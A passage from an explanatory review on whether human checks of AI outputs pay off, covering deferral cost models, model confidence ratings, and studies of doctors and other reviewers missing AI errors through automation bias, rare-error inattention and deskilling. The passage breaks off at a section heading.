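*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) measures the effect of reviewer accuracy in a simulation of an environmental monitoring system, which was not a language model. Without review, the system was right in 92.7% of cases. Passing doubtful cases to a reviewer with 95% accuracy raised that to 93.6%, but a reviewer with 90% accuracy lowered it to 91.3%. With a 70% accurate reviewer, overall accuracy was only 84.2%, even when the system took the reviewer's accuracy into account and passed on fewer cases. The benefit of review also depended on the cost of a miss. When that cost was low, review cost slightly more than it saved. When misses cost twenty times as much, the total cost was 78% lower with review than without it.

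The choice of which cases to defer also affects what the deployer can learn. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers a setting in which experts have a backlog and the system receives feedback late, and only on the cases it defers to them. A hospital using such a system would not learn that it misses some type of error unless someone also read a random sample of the cases it did not defer.

The choice of which outputs to review first should depend on whether an error can be fixed and how much it matters, as well as how likely it is. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) multiply the chance of error by how fixable the error is and how much it matters, then divide by the cost of review. They tested this score on 720 answers, half of them deliberately wrong, with time to review 144. Ranking by risk alone selected about 43 repairable errors for review, while ranking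 by the combined score selected about 102. Almost all the answers selected by each method were wrong, so the gain came from choosing errors that somebody could fix.

But the combined score also left more of the severe errors unreviewed. In one run, none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of a finding went to the reviewer, because the source didn't point to one specific correction. The test gave no credit for blocking an answer, though blocking is often sensible when an error is serious and hard to repair. A deployer who adopts such a score should count blocking as a remedy.

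### Is the model's stated confidence a good flag?

The simplest way to choose which answers a person should check is to ask the model how sure it is, but the model generates that reply the same way it generates any other text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training teaches a model to imitate confident or doubtful wording, but not how often people who use that wording are right. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six laboratories to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Of the 167 wrong answers that came with a rating, 120 were rated roughly 80 or higher. A hospital that reviewed only answers rated below 80 would have missed most of those errors.

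An overconfident model can still help select answers for human review, because selective review only needs the ranking to be right. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on 87 open conjectures in geometry. The model put its average chance of success at 62% and resolved 10%, but its estimates were "directionally correct". A deployer could use cases with known answers to set the threshold for review, rather than take the stated percentages at face value. This fails if a model gives nearly every answer the same rating. In the six-laboratory comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost all its answers between 90 and 100, which makes them hard to rank.

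*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and two of them gave more accurate confidence ratings than the human tester. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings clearly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. But the model with the most right answers did not give the best confidence ratings, so a deployer cannot assume that a model with a high test score will be good at flagging answers for a human to check.

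Whether a human check is worth its cost also depends on the task. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four models on six kinds of document work from financial firms. When the tools stated no confidence, reviewers would have had to read everything to keep the remaining errors below 1%. When the tools had to cite sources and state their confidence, reviewers could skip about half, and the remaining errors stayed below 1% in 17 of 20 setups. On summaries of long documents, however, the confidence ratings were barely better than chance. A correct statement was rated above a wrong one only about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random ratings. This is a small study by one independent researcher, but it tested each threshold for skipping review on cases not used to set it, as a deployer should.

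### What happens when the model improves?

If errors become rarer and reviewers stay equally alert, review eventually stops paying. In practice the catch rate may fall along with the error rate, since people find it hard to watch for something that almost never happens. With the other values of the example unchanged:

| Error rate | Catch rate | Value without review | Value with review | Escaped errors per 1,000 reviewed outputs |
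|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 | −10 | +1.9 | 4 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0 | +3.9 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 0 | −1.1 | 7 |
| 0.2% | 0.3 | +8 | +4.5 | 1.4 |

If users relax their checking enough, more errors can therefore get through even when the model makes half as many. In the third row, the deployer has a better model than in the first but gets a worse result.

As errors become rarer, reviewers can catch a smaller share of them even if nobody gets bored. In Lijo's mathematical model, a worker searches each draft for an error that takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to undo if it escapes. The worker stops when further searching would take more time than it is likely to save. For error rates above about 0.85%, the best plan lets errors escape at the same rate, 0.85%. The worker therefore catches 92% of errors when 10% of drafts are wrong, 58% when 2% are, and 15%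 when 1% are. Until the error rate falls to about 0.85%, a better language model makes the work faster but not more accurate. The constant escape rate depends on an assumption about how quickly searching finds errors, and under other assumptions it varies somewhat.

The worker should stop checking when the error rate is below 0.85%, but someone first has to establish that it is that low. Lijo calculates that doing so with 95% confidence takes 352 audited drafts with no errors. The number of error-free audits needed is roughly three divided by the error rate to be ruled out, so ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million.

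Dropping human checks also has a delayed drawback. In the theoretical model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), an organisation whose routine checks improve invests less in people who can check without them. Its expected costs fall, so the choice is rational on average, but the organisation detects fewer errors if the routine checks break down.

### What the average leaves out

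An average treats a loss of 1,000 in one case out of fifty the same as a loss of 20 in every case. That is reasonable for a business that can absorb its mistakes, but much less so where one error can kill a patient or bankrupt the firm, because later gains don't undo either. H is also hardest to estimate for events that have never happened. For such harms, a deployer can set a limit on the worst outcome and use the rule only to choose among the options that stay within it.

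An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors occur together. A two per cent rate could mean twenty unrelated mistakes in every thousand replies, or a single misunderstanding that ruins every reply on one day out of fifty. Both have the same pH, but only the second can overwhelm a clinic. Adding a second model as a checker helps less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, although leaked answers in the training text may explain part of this. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier theoretical work in which a shared scoring rule looks best to each organisation but leaves society worse off than independent, less precise judgements would.

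The rule also depends on whose harm is included in H. Suppose the deployer in the example bears only a tenth of the harm and customers bear the rest. For the deployer, H is then 100, so unreviewed use is worth +8 and review by the better reviewer only +5.5. The deployer will therefore skip review, even though everyone together loses 10 per output. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that this pressure will grow because automation is getting cheaper while expert checking is getting more expensive. Liability rules can make review the better choice for the deployer by shifting part of the harm back onto it.

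Some reasons for a human check fall outside the cost-benefit calculation. If a person is entitled to a hearing before losing a benefit, an agency can't cancel the hearing because it costs more than the errors it prevents. Similarly, the need for accountability may justify an approval step even where it catches few errors.

### Applying the rule without exact numbers

Few deployers know all seven quantities, but they can usually judge roughly where an application falls. Aalto University's teaching material *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation* suggests asking how serious a wrong answer would be, whether the action is reversible, whether the task needs judgement or accountability, and whether it affects someone's rights or safety. The first two questions concern H. A wrong internal note wastes a few minutes, while a wrong payment may lose the firm the full amount unless it can recall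 the money. Making an action reversible is often cheaper than reviewing it, and doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention.

Volume mostly affects the catch rate, c. Reviewing a thousand outputs a day at three minutes each takes fifty hours. Two people working eight hours each would have less than a minute per output, so a catch rate measured in a low-volume pilot would no longer apply. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once material persistently exceeds reviewers' capacity. It cites academic publishing, where about one in twenty papers that passed peer review at two large computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented. Before launch, a deployer should multiply the expected volume by a realistic review time and compare the result with the reviewer hours available. If there are too few hours, the deployer can flag fewer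 outputs for review or produce fewer outputs.

If we ignore the model's running time, the method of Patwardhan and colleagues saves time only if the percentage of outputs that are good enough to use is higher than review time as a percentage of the original working time. In their data, review took 27% as long as the task. GPT-5's work beat the expert's in 39% of comparisons, so using it saved time, while GPT-4o's did so in 12.5%, so using it added time. A deployer can estimate both percentages from a few dozen tasks.

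The ratio varies widely between tasks. A clerk can compare an extracted fee with the contract in seconds, and Ahuja concludes that a tool for such work is worthwhile even if somebody checks every field. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) places product strategy and frontier research at the other extreme because no automatic test can confirm the output, and a person must both specify the work and verify it. Checking also has no natural end point. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering quoted in Wilkins's *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (2026), points out that a worker doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what form it might take.

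Better tools can increase the benefit of a human check relative to its cost. In the user study of *U-Lens* (2026), an interface that helps readers deal with uncertainty in long answers cut the average check from 3.52 minutes to 2.65. Participants had five checks each, and the number they wasted on passages without errors fell from 1.75 to 0.13. Without such help, checking judgement-heavy work properly can mean redoing most of the task, and a deployer who budgets less time than that is paying for approval without a proper check.

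## How well do people catch a model's mistakes?

Whether review is worthwhile depends largely on what share of the model's mistakes reviewers catch, yet few deployers have measured this. Researchers have tested how people handle a machine's wrong advice, most often with doctors, and the results are mostly discouraging. They are also easy to misread, because studies compare the reviewed system with different baselines. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, suggest that oversight can count as successful if the person and the system together do better than the system alone, or if they at least do no worse than the person alone.

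If a clinic's replies are less accurate after review than before it, the reviewers are adding errors. If the reviewed replies are less accurate than what the same doctors would write unaided, the clinic would do better without the model. A study that leaves out either comparison can't rule out the corresponding problem.

Whether a reviewer improves on the system depends on false alarms as well as catches. Let a be the share of the system's answers that are right, with c and f again the catch rate and the false alarm rate. Suppose each catch turns a wrong answer into a right one, and each false alarm does the reverse. The share of right answers after review is then

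a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c,

which exceeds a only if c/f > a/(1 − a). With a system that is right 90% of the time, the catch rate must be more than nine times the false alarm rate. With one that is right 99% of the time, it must be more than 99 times as high. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and spoils 10% of correct answers would pull a 90% accurate system down to 87%. Better models therefore make it harder for a reviewer to add anything, even one who is as alert as before.

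### What people and systems achieve together

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper expresses the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

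People working with a system did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the system, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the system outperformed people.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with earlier experiments that used the same interface, participant pool and system accuracy for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the system alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the system alone 73%, and the two together 90%. To raise accuracy from 73% to 90%, the participants must have corrected at least 63% of the system's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better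 when to distrust advice about it. This seems plausible, but they did not test it directly.

The pooled average does not reliably predict the result for any particular application, because results varied greatly between experiments and nearly all of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance. Combinations showed a loss in tasks where people chose between fixed options, but a small gain in tasks where they created something, such as text or an image. That gain could be chance, since only 34 of the 370 measurements came from creative tasks. The search for studies also ended seven months after ChatGPT's release, so the results provide little evidence about current language models.

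*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind that average and argues that it is too pessimistic. In a typical experiment, people had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and nobody told them which answers had been right, so they had little chance to learn when the system fails. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback, and their results were somewhat better, by an estimated 0.34 (95% credible interval −0.01 to 0.69). The gap was larger where the system explained its answers. When people got both explanations and feedback, they and the system together tended to beat the better of the two alone, but with explanations and no feedback they clearly did worse than the better of the two.

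None of the 74 papers varied feedback at random, so other differences between the experiments may explain why those with feedback had better results. The experiments with pessimistic results may also be closer to ordinary work, where people often get no feedback. For example, a doctor who sends a patient a wrong reply often never finds out.

Even immediate feedback does not always help. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians recruited online to treat 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were in fact unrelated to recovery, and in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

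The physicians saw each outcome immediately, yet they treated 89% of the patients the AI recommended and only 56% of the others. Asked afterwards how well the drug worked, on a scale where the correct answer was 50, they gave 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians did not realise this.

The setting was extreme because the physicians had no symptoms or history to go on, so they could not use their medical knowledge. But the study shows how following a system can hide its mistakes. A physician who withholds a drug from patients with an unfavourable label collects less evidence that the label is wrong.

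### Doctors who consult a language model

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the American trial in which physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. Physicians with the model therefore did no worse than unaided physicians, but much worse than the model alone.

| Task | Source | People alone | System alone | Together |
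|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written cases, American physicians (medians) | Goh and colleagues | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Written cases, physicians in Pakistan | *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* | 43% | about 83% | 71% |
| Fake hotel reviews | Vaccaro and colleagues | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird images | Vaccaro and colleagues | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the American study, the physicians using GPT-4 lost points mostly by not getting good answers out of it or not accepting them, rather than by missing its errors, since a model that scores 92% makes few. They may never have seen answers as good as those that scored 92%, because Goh and colleagues had refined their own instructions to GPT-4, while nine of the 25 physicians with access to it had used the chatbot at most once. The 92% comes from only three runs through six cases, and the model's lead over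 unaided physicians could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a later experiment that looked at what happens when the model is wrong. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. In 140 of the consultations, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed likely diagnoses. The doctors could name up to three diagnoses, and they included the right one in 75% of the assisted consultations and 65% of the others.

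The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations in which doctors could see it, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of these (57%). Doctors would probably have made some of these mistakes without seeing the suggestion. The assistant also ran in the background of the other consultations, where its suggestions were hidden, and there the doctor's first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion in 19 of 47 cases (40%).

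These doctors found the same cases hard as the assistant did and made the same mistakes without seeing its advice, so deference can't explain their errors. The remaining difference of about 17 points may reflect deference, though with so few cases it could also be chance (P = 0.09). For a deployer, the 40% matters at least as much as the difference. A reviewer who would have made the same mistake unaided is unlikely to catch it in the model's output, and telling that reviewer to be more careful won't help much.

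The assistant seemed to help most with the hardest quarter of cases, where it raised the success rate by about 44 points, and to do slight harm with the easiest. Part of this pattern is probably an artefact, because the researchers ranked the cases by how badly unassisted doctors had done on them. Some would have done badly by chance, making a case look harder than it is and inflating the apparent gain from assistance. The unassisted doctors also had no reference works, which they would have in a clinic. The paper's affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

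### Errors planted by researchers

Errors in ordinary use are too scattered to count easily, so researchers often plant them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the errors were to be subtle and clinically significant, but ones a trained doctor should be able to identify.

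Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given partly flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases contained no planted error. If the advice did no harm in those three cases, physicians lost about 28 points in each case where it was wrong. The effect was probably larger for physicians who read the advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted it.

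Every physician in this trial received advice, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. There is some reason to doubt that it was, because physicians without a model scored only 43% in the other Pakistani trial, which used a similar scoring plan. If the cases were comparable, physicians with advice that was wrong half the time still did much better than physicians with none. The trial also can't show how much the training helped, because everyone had received it. Twenty hours of training did not remove the problem, and a later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether changing how physicians see the advice works better.

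A study of drafted patient messages comes closest to the review many hospitals now rely on. In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to check and edit. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed the signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

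In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians each reviewed four faulty drafts and missed two thirds of them on average. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. In the worked example used for the decision rule above, a reviewer who caught about one third of errors would be worth the cost of review, but the application would still lose about 7 per output.

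Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without edits, and at least 65% missed the error, so at least a fifth edited the draft but left the error in place. A manager who took edits as evidence of careful reading would have counted those physicians as good reviewers. Of all the physicians, 90% said they trusted the tool and 75% said its drafts were safe to use.

The experiment had only 20 participants and four errors, so the exact rate is uncertain, and no comparison group wrote replies unaided. The physicians also had to work on every draft, while doctors in practice can ignore them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts they received. An error in a discarded draft harms nobody, and doctors may discard bad drafts more often than good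 ones. That would make the real system safer than the experiment suggests, but no figures confirm it.

Experience helps somewhat. In the mammogram experiment from *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of very experienced radiologists to 45.5%. When given wrong suggestions, moderately experienced readers were correct 24.8% of the time and the least experienced 19.8%.

Yet radiologists did better with AI support in a large trial of real breast screening, which the same review describes. The trial covered almost 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists read half of the women's mammograms with support from an AI system, and two radiologists read each of the rest, as is standard. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, compared with 5.0 with standard reading. They correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, and the total reading workload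 was 44% lower with AI support.

The two results are compatible because the planted-error studies measure what happens when a system is wrong, while the Swedish trial averages over all cases, whether the system was right or wrong. A clinic can benefit overall from a system even if its doctors usually miss the system's errors, as long as those errors are rare and the system finds enough that the doctors would have overlooked. The missed errors still harm some patients. Planted-error studies may even overstate how often reviewers catch errors in practice, because half of the cases in Pakistan and 22% of the messages in the American study contained errors. Reviewers in ordinary use see errors much less often and may be less attentive.

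### When a good system goes bad

Reviewers might notice when a system breaks down, even if they miss single errors. Schlicker and colleagues tested this with 48 participants in Germany, whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system that gave its own verdict. The researchers told them the system had been 96% accurate in tests, but it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

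The system, which was not a language model, produced only a single label, so fluent prose could not have misled the participants.

The accuracy of people using the system fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten. At the start they did worse than the system, which was right 90% of the time, so they must have rejected correct verdicts in at least 9% of cases, and more if they caught any of its errors. After the system deteriorated, they did better than it did but worse than people working unaided. At each stage, either the system alone or people alone did better than the two together.

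The system's verdict was wrong in each of the last ten cases, so the participants' accuracy there was also the rate at which they caught its mistakes. That rate was 58%, only slightly better than chance. There were just two possible answers, so anyone who realised that the system was always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite. Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed.

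Half of the participants had to record their own classification before they saw the system's, a method called cognitive forcing. This should protect against deference, because people can compare the advice with their own judgement. Overall it made no difference, and in the last ten cases these participants did worse than those who saw the advice first, with 52% correct against 65%. Their initial classifications stayed about as accurate throughout, so some of them must have recorded the right answer and then changed it.

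One possible reason is that participants who judged first became less confident in their initial answers, although these had not got worse. This confidence fell sooner than their trust in the system. They had been told that the system was 96% accurate, and as they disagreed with it more often, many apparently concluded that they were at fault. Schlicker and colleagues regard this explanation as tentative.

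A real system would probably fail less abruptly. The blocks came in a fixed order, so tiredness may have contributed to the decline. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with an image from a different recording, to give an extra warning that something had gone wrong. This makes it harder to tell how much of the final drop came from the false verdicts. The participants had no patient to examine and no other test results. Experience made no measurable difference to their performance, although 46% had none and few had a great deal.

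In Tao and colleagues' trial in China, specialists did not seem to copy the chatbot's reports. The researchers trained a program to distinguish the clinical notes of patients who had used the chatbot from those of patients who had not, and it did barely better than chance. They take this as strong evidence that the specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's conclusions. One would also expect this result if specialists mostly ignored the medical content of the reports. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial does not measure how often specialists catch mistakes.

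### Where people do catch errors

Reviewers of dictated notes do far better. *For the Record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians also did fairly well in a study of electrocardiograms that *Black Box Warning* describes. When a machine wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, they accepted the report in a quarter of cases. These missed errors led to unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

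A well-known study from outside medicine, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), looked at staff at an American child welfare hotline who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A statistical tool gave each report a risk score, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had the caller's account, which the tool did not use, and could look up the family's records themselves.

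Overrides by managers and judges have a worse record. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. People hired with the test stayed in their jobs about 15% longer, but managers who more often overrode its recommendations made worse hires on average. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined judges who could override an algorithm when deciding on bail. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better.

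None of these tools was a language model, and the cases aren't directly comparable. The hotline staff faced a fault that made some scores wrong, while the managers and judges disagreed with tools that worked as designed. Letting people override a tool is therefore more useful for protecting against breakdowns than for improving sound predictions case by case. The exceptional judges show that some people can also improve on sound predictions, but a deployer would need records of past overrides and their results to identify them.

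### What makes the difference

The clearest advantage a reviewer can have is information the system lacks. A doctor checking a note she dictated knows what she said, and a hotline worker has heard the caller. The participants in Schlicker and colleagues' study heard the same recording the system had classified and knew nothing else about the patient's condition. When they disagreed with the system, they could only weigh its judgement against their own, and they had been told that the system was very accurate. A hospital that wants its doctors to catch errors in drafted replies should probably assign each reply to a doctor who knows the patient, because a colleague from a shared pool has little more information than the model.

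Errors are also easier to catch when they are visible in the output. A garbled word in a dictated sentence stands out, and a reader who notices it usually knows what should be there. A missing warning is harder to notice. Only 5 of Biro's 20 physicians noticed that the draft about the sick child lacked a warning about diabetic ketoacidosis. But people can miss visible errors too. All 20 physicians had the misspelled medicine name on the screen, and at least 13 left it uncorrected.

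Being good at the task without help is the condition with the broadest support. It distinguishes the bird image task from the hotel review task, and in the mammogram experiment the most experienced readers were best at resisting wrong suggestions. Yet Schlicker and colleagues' participants kept their skill throughout and still followed a failing system. Reviewers need both the skill to recognise an error and enough trust in that skill to act on it.

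This condition is becoming harder to meet. GPT-4 outscored unaided American physicians on written cases in 2023, and models have improved a great deal since. As models outperform their reviewers on more tasks, fewer reviewers will be able to improve the output by judgement alone, and the value of a human check will depend more on what information the reviewer has about the case that the model lacks.

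A deployer can test its own reviewers by having them do some cases unaided and some with the model, then comparing both results with the model's own. Adding a few known errors to the assisted cases gives an estimate of the catch rate, but a small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If reviewers catch 12 out of 20 independent planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere between about 36% and 81%. In the worked example, reviewed use is worthwhile at some rates in that range, but at others the deployer should switch the application off.

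## Why does review turn into a formality?

Outside experiments, a reviewer may go days without seeing a serious error, does the job for months or years, and usually has an employer who wants the queue cleared. Under those conditions, even a conscientious person can start approving outputs without checking them.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

Psychologists have studied rare errors mostly through visual search, in which people look for a target in a cluttered picture. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners show this low-prevalence effect too, and drivers are more likely to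 miss road hazards when hazards are rare.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect with signal detection theory, which treats separately how well people can tell targets from other things and how much evidence they want before reporting one. When targets become rare, people's ability to tell them apart stays about the same, but they demand more evidence.

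Up to a point this is rational. Suppose each draft gives a reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks. The impressions follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for correct drafts and on 2 for faulty ones. A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low should object when the impression exceeds

1 + ½ ln[(1 − p)L / (pH)],

where, as before, p is the share of faulty drafts, L the cost of a false alarm and H the harm from a missed error.

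| Faulty drafts | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Errors missed | Correct drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | Equal | 54% | 2% |
| 1% | Equal | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 times as high | 16% | 16% |

The reviewer is equally able to tell errors from correct outputs in every row. In the third row, a reviewer who tries only to be right as often as possible is right 99% of the time but misses nine out of ten errors. People in experiments generally adjust in the same direction, but less than this.

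Inattention is a separate cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search 1,420 pictures for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the pictures for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the pictures, they asked whether the participant had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites research from 1950 which found that even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

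Inattention may matter more than the raised threshold in ordinary review. In several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues discuss, people raised their threshold only if they were told after each picture whether they had been right. Few office reviewers get such feedback. Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback, and their participants still missed more of the rare targets. But searching for a T is much simpler than reading a letter for a missing warning, so the size of the effect in these experiments is a poor guide to how many faulty letters a reviewer would miss.

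Adding reviewers does not always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people who labelled data also missed more targets when targets were rarer. Pooling several people's judgements reduced misses in every condition except one with 10% targets, where individuals already missed more than half. If three reviewers each miss 60% of errors independently and the majority decides, the group misses about 65%. If a single objection is enough to stop a draft, the group misses only about 22% but raises more false alarms.

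### The first answer and the fluent answer

A reviewer who reads a draft before forming an opinion tends to start from the draft and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. A system's failure to flag a problem can have a similar effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a small experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without prompts from an AI system. The researchers deliberately included many system errors. Among the cancers that the system had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the system.

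The same review cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians identical wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so some of the problem would remain even if a respected colleague wrote the drafts.

Fluent text probably makes reviewers less careful. When a person writes, polish is some evidence of care, and readers save time by relying on it. Kabir and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with answers from people. They found mistakes in 52% of ChatGPT's answers, and participants overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time. Participants who preferred ChatGPT's answers often mentioned how complete and well written they were. But the researchers did not test the same mistakes in clumsy prose, so the result does not show how often participants missed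 mistakes because of the style.

### What happens to skill over time

Bainbridge wrote about process plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers had automated normal operation and left operators to step in when something went wrong. Manual skill fades without practice, so an experienced operator who has only monitored for years may handle the controls like a beginner. Operators also forget knowledge they rarely use. Yet they have to take over just when the process is abnormal and requires more skill than usual.

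An operator who must intervene immediately also has no time to get a feel for what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. She also worried that the first generation of operators to monitor automated plants relied on skills they had learned by hand, which later generations could not be expected to have. At one plant she knew, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process back to manual.

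She pointed out that an organisation automates a decision because the computer makes it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the computer is deciding well. She also observed that operators who had to keep a log could write down the numbers without noticing what they were, so requiring paperwork does not solve the problem. A person reviewing a language model's output can likewise click an approval button without noticing what the output says.

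Bainbridge argued from experience and a few earlier studies. The best-known recent evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews the results of Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors had begun to use a tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but they still did some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations in the three months before the tool arrived and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

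This was a simple before-and-after comparison, so a change in patients or the season could explain part of the fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, looked for the same effect in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had a detection tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

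| Doctors | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the tool was gone. Six of the thirteen doctors had a lower rate than at the start, five had a higher one and two had about the same one.

The two studies can be reconciled. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and end once doctors stop using the tool. The Norwegian results are also compatible with a real decline. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the tool's removal were 0.93 times the original odds, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a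 fall in the detection rate from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as in Poland. The experienced doctors may never have relied much on the tool, since it did not improve their results.

The Polish situation is the relevant one for a deployer, because reviewers normally keep using the application they supervise. But both studies measured how well doctors find growths by themselves, not whether they notice the tool's mistakes.

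### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

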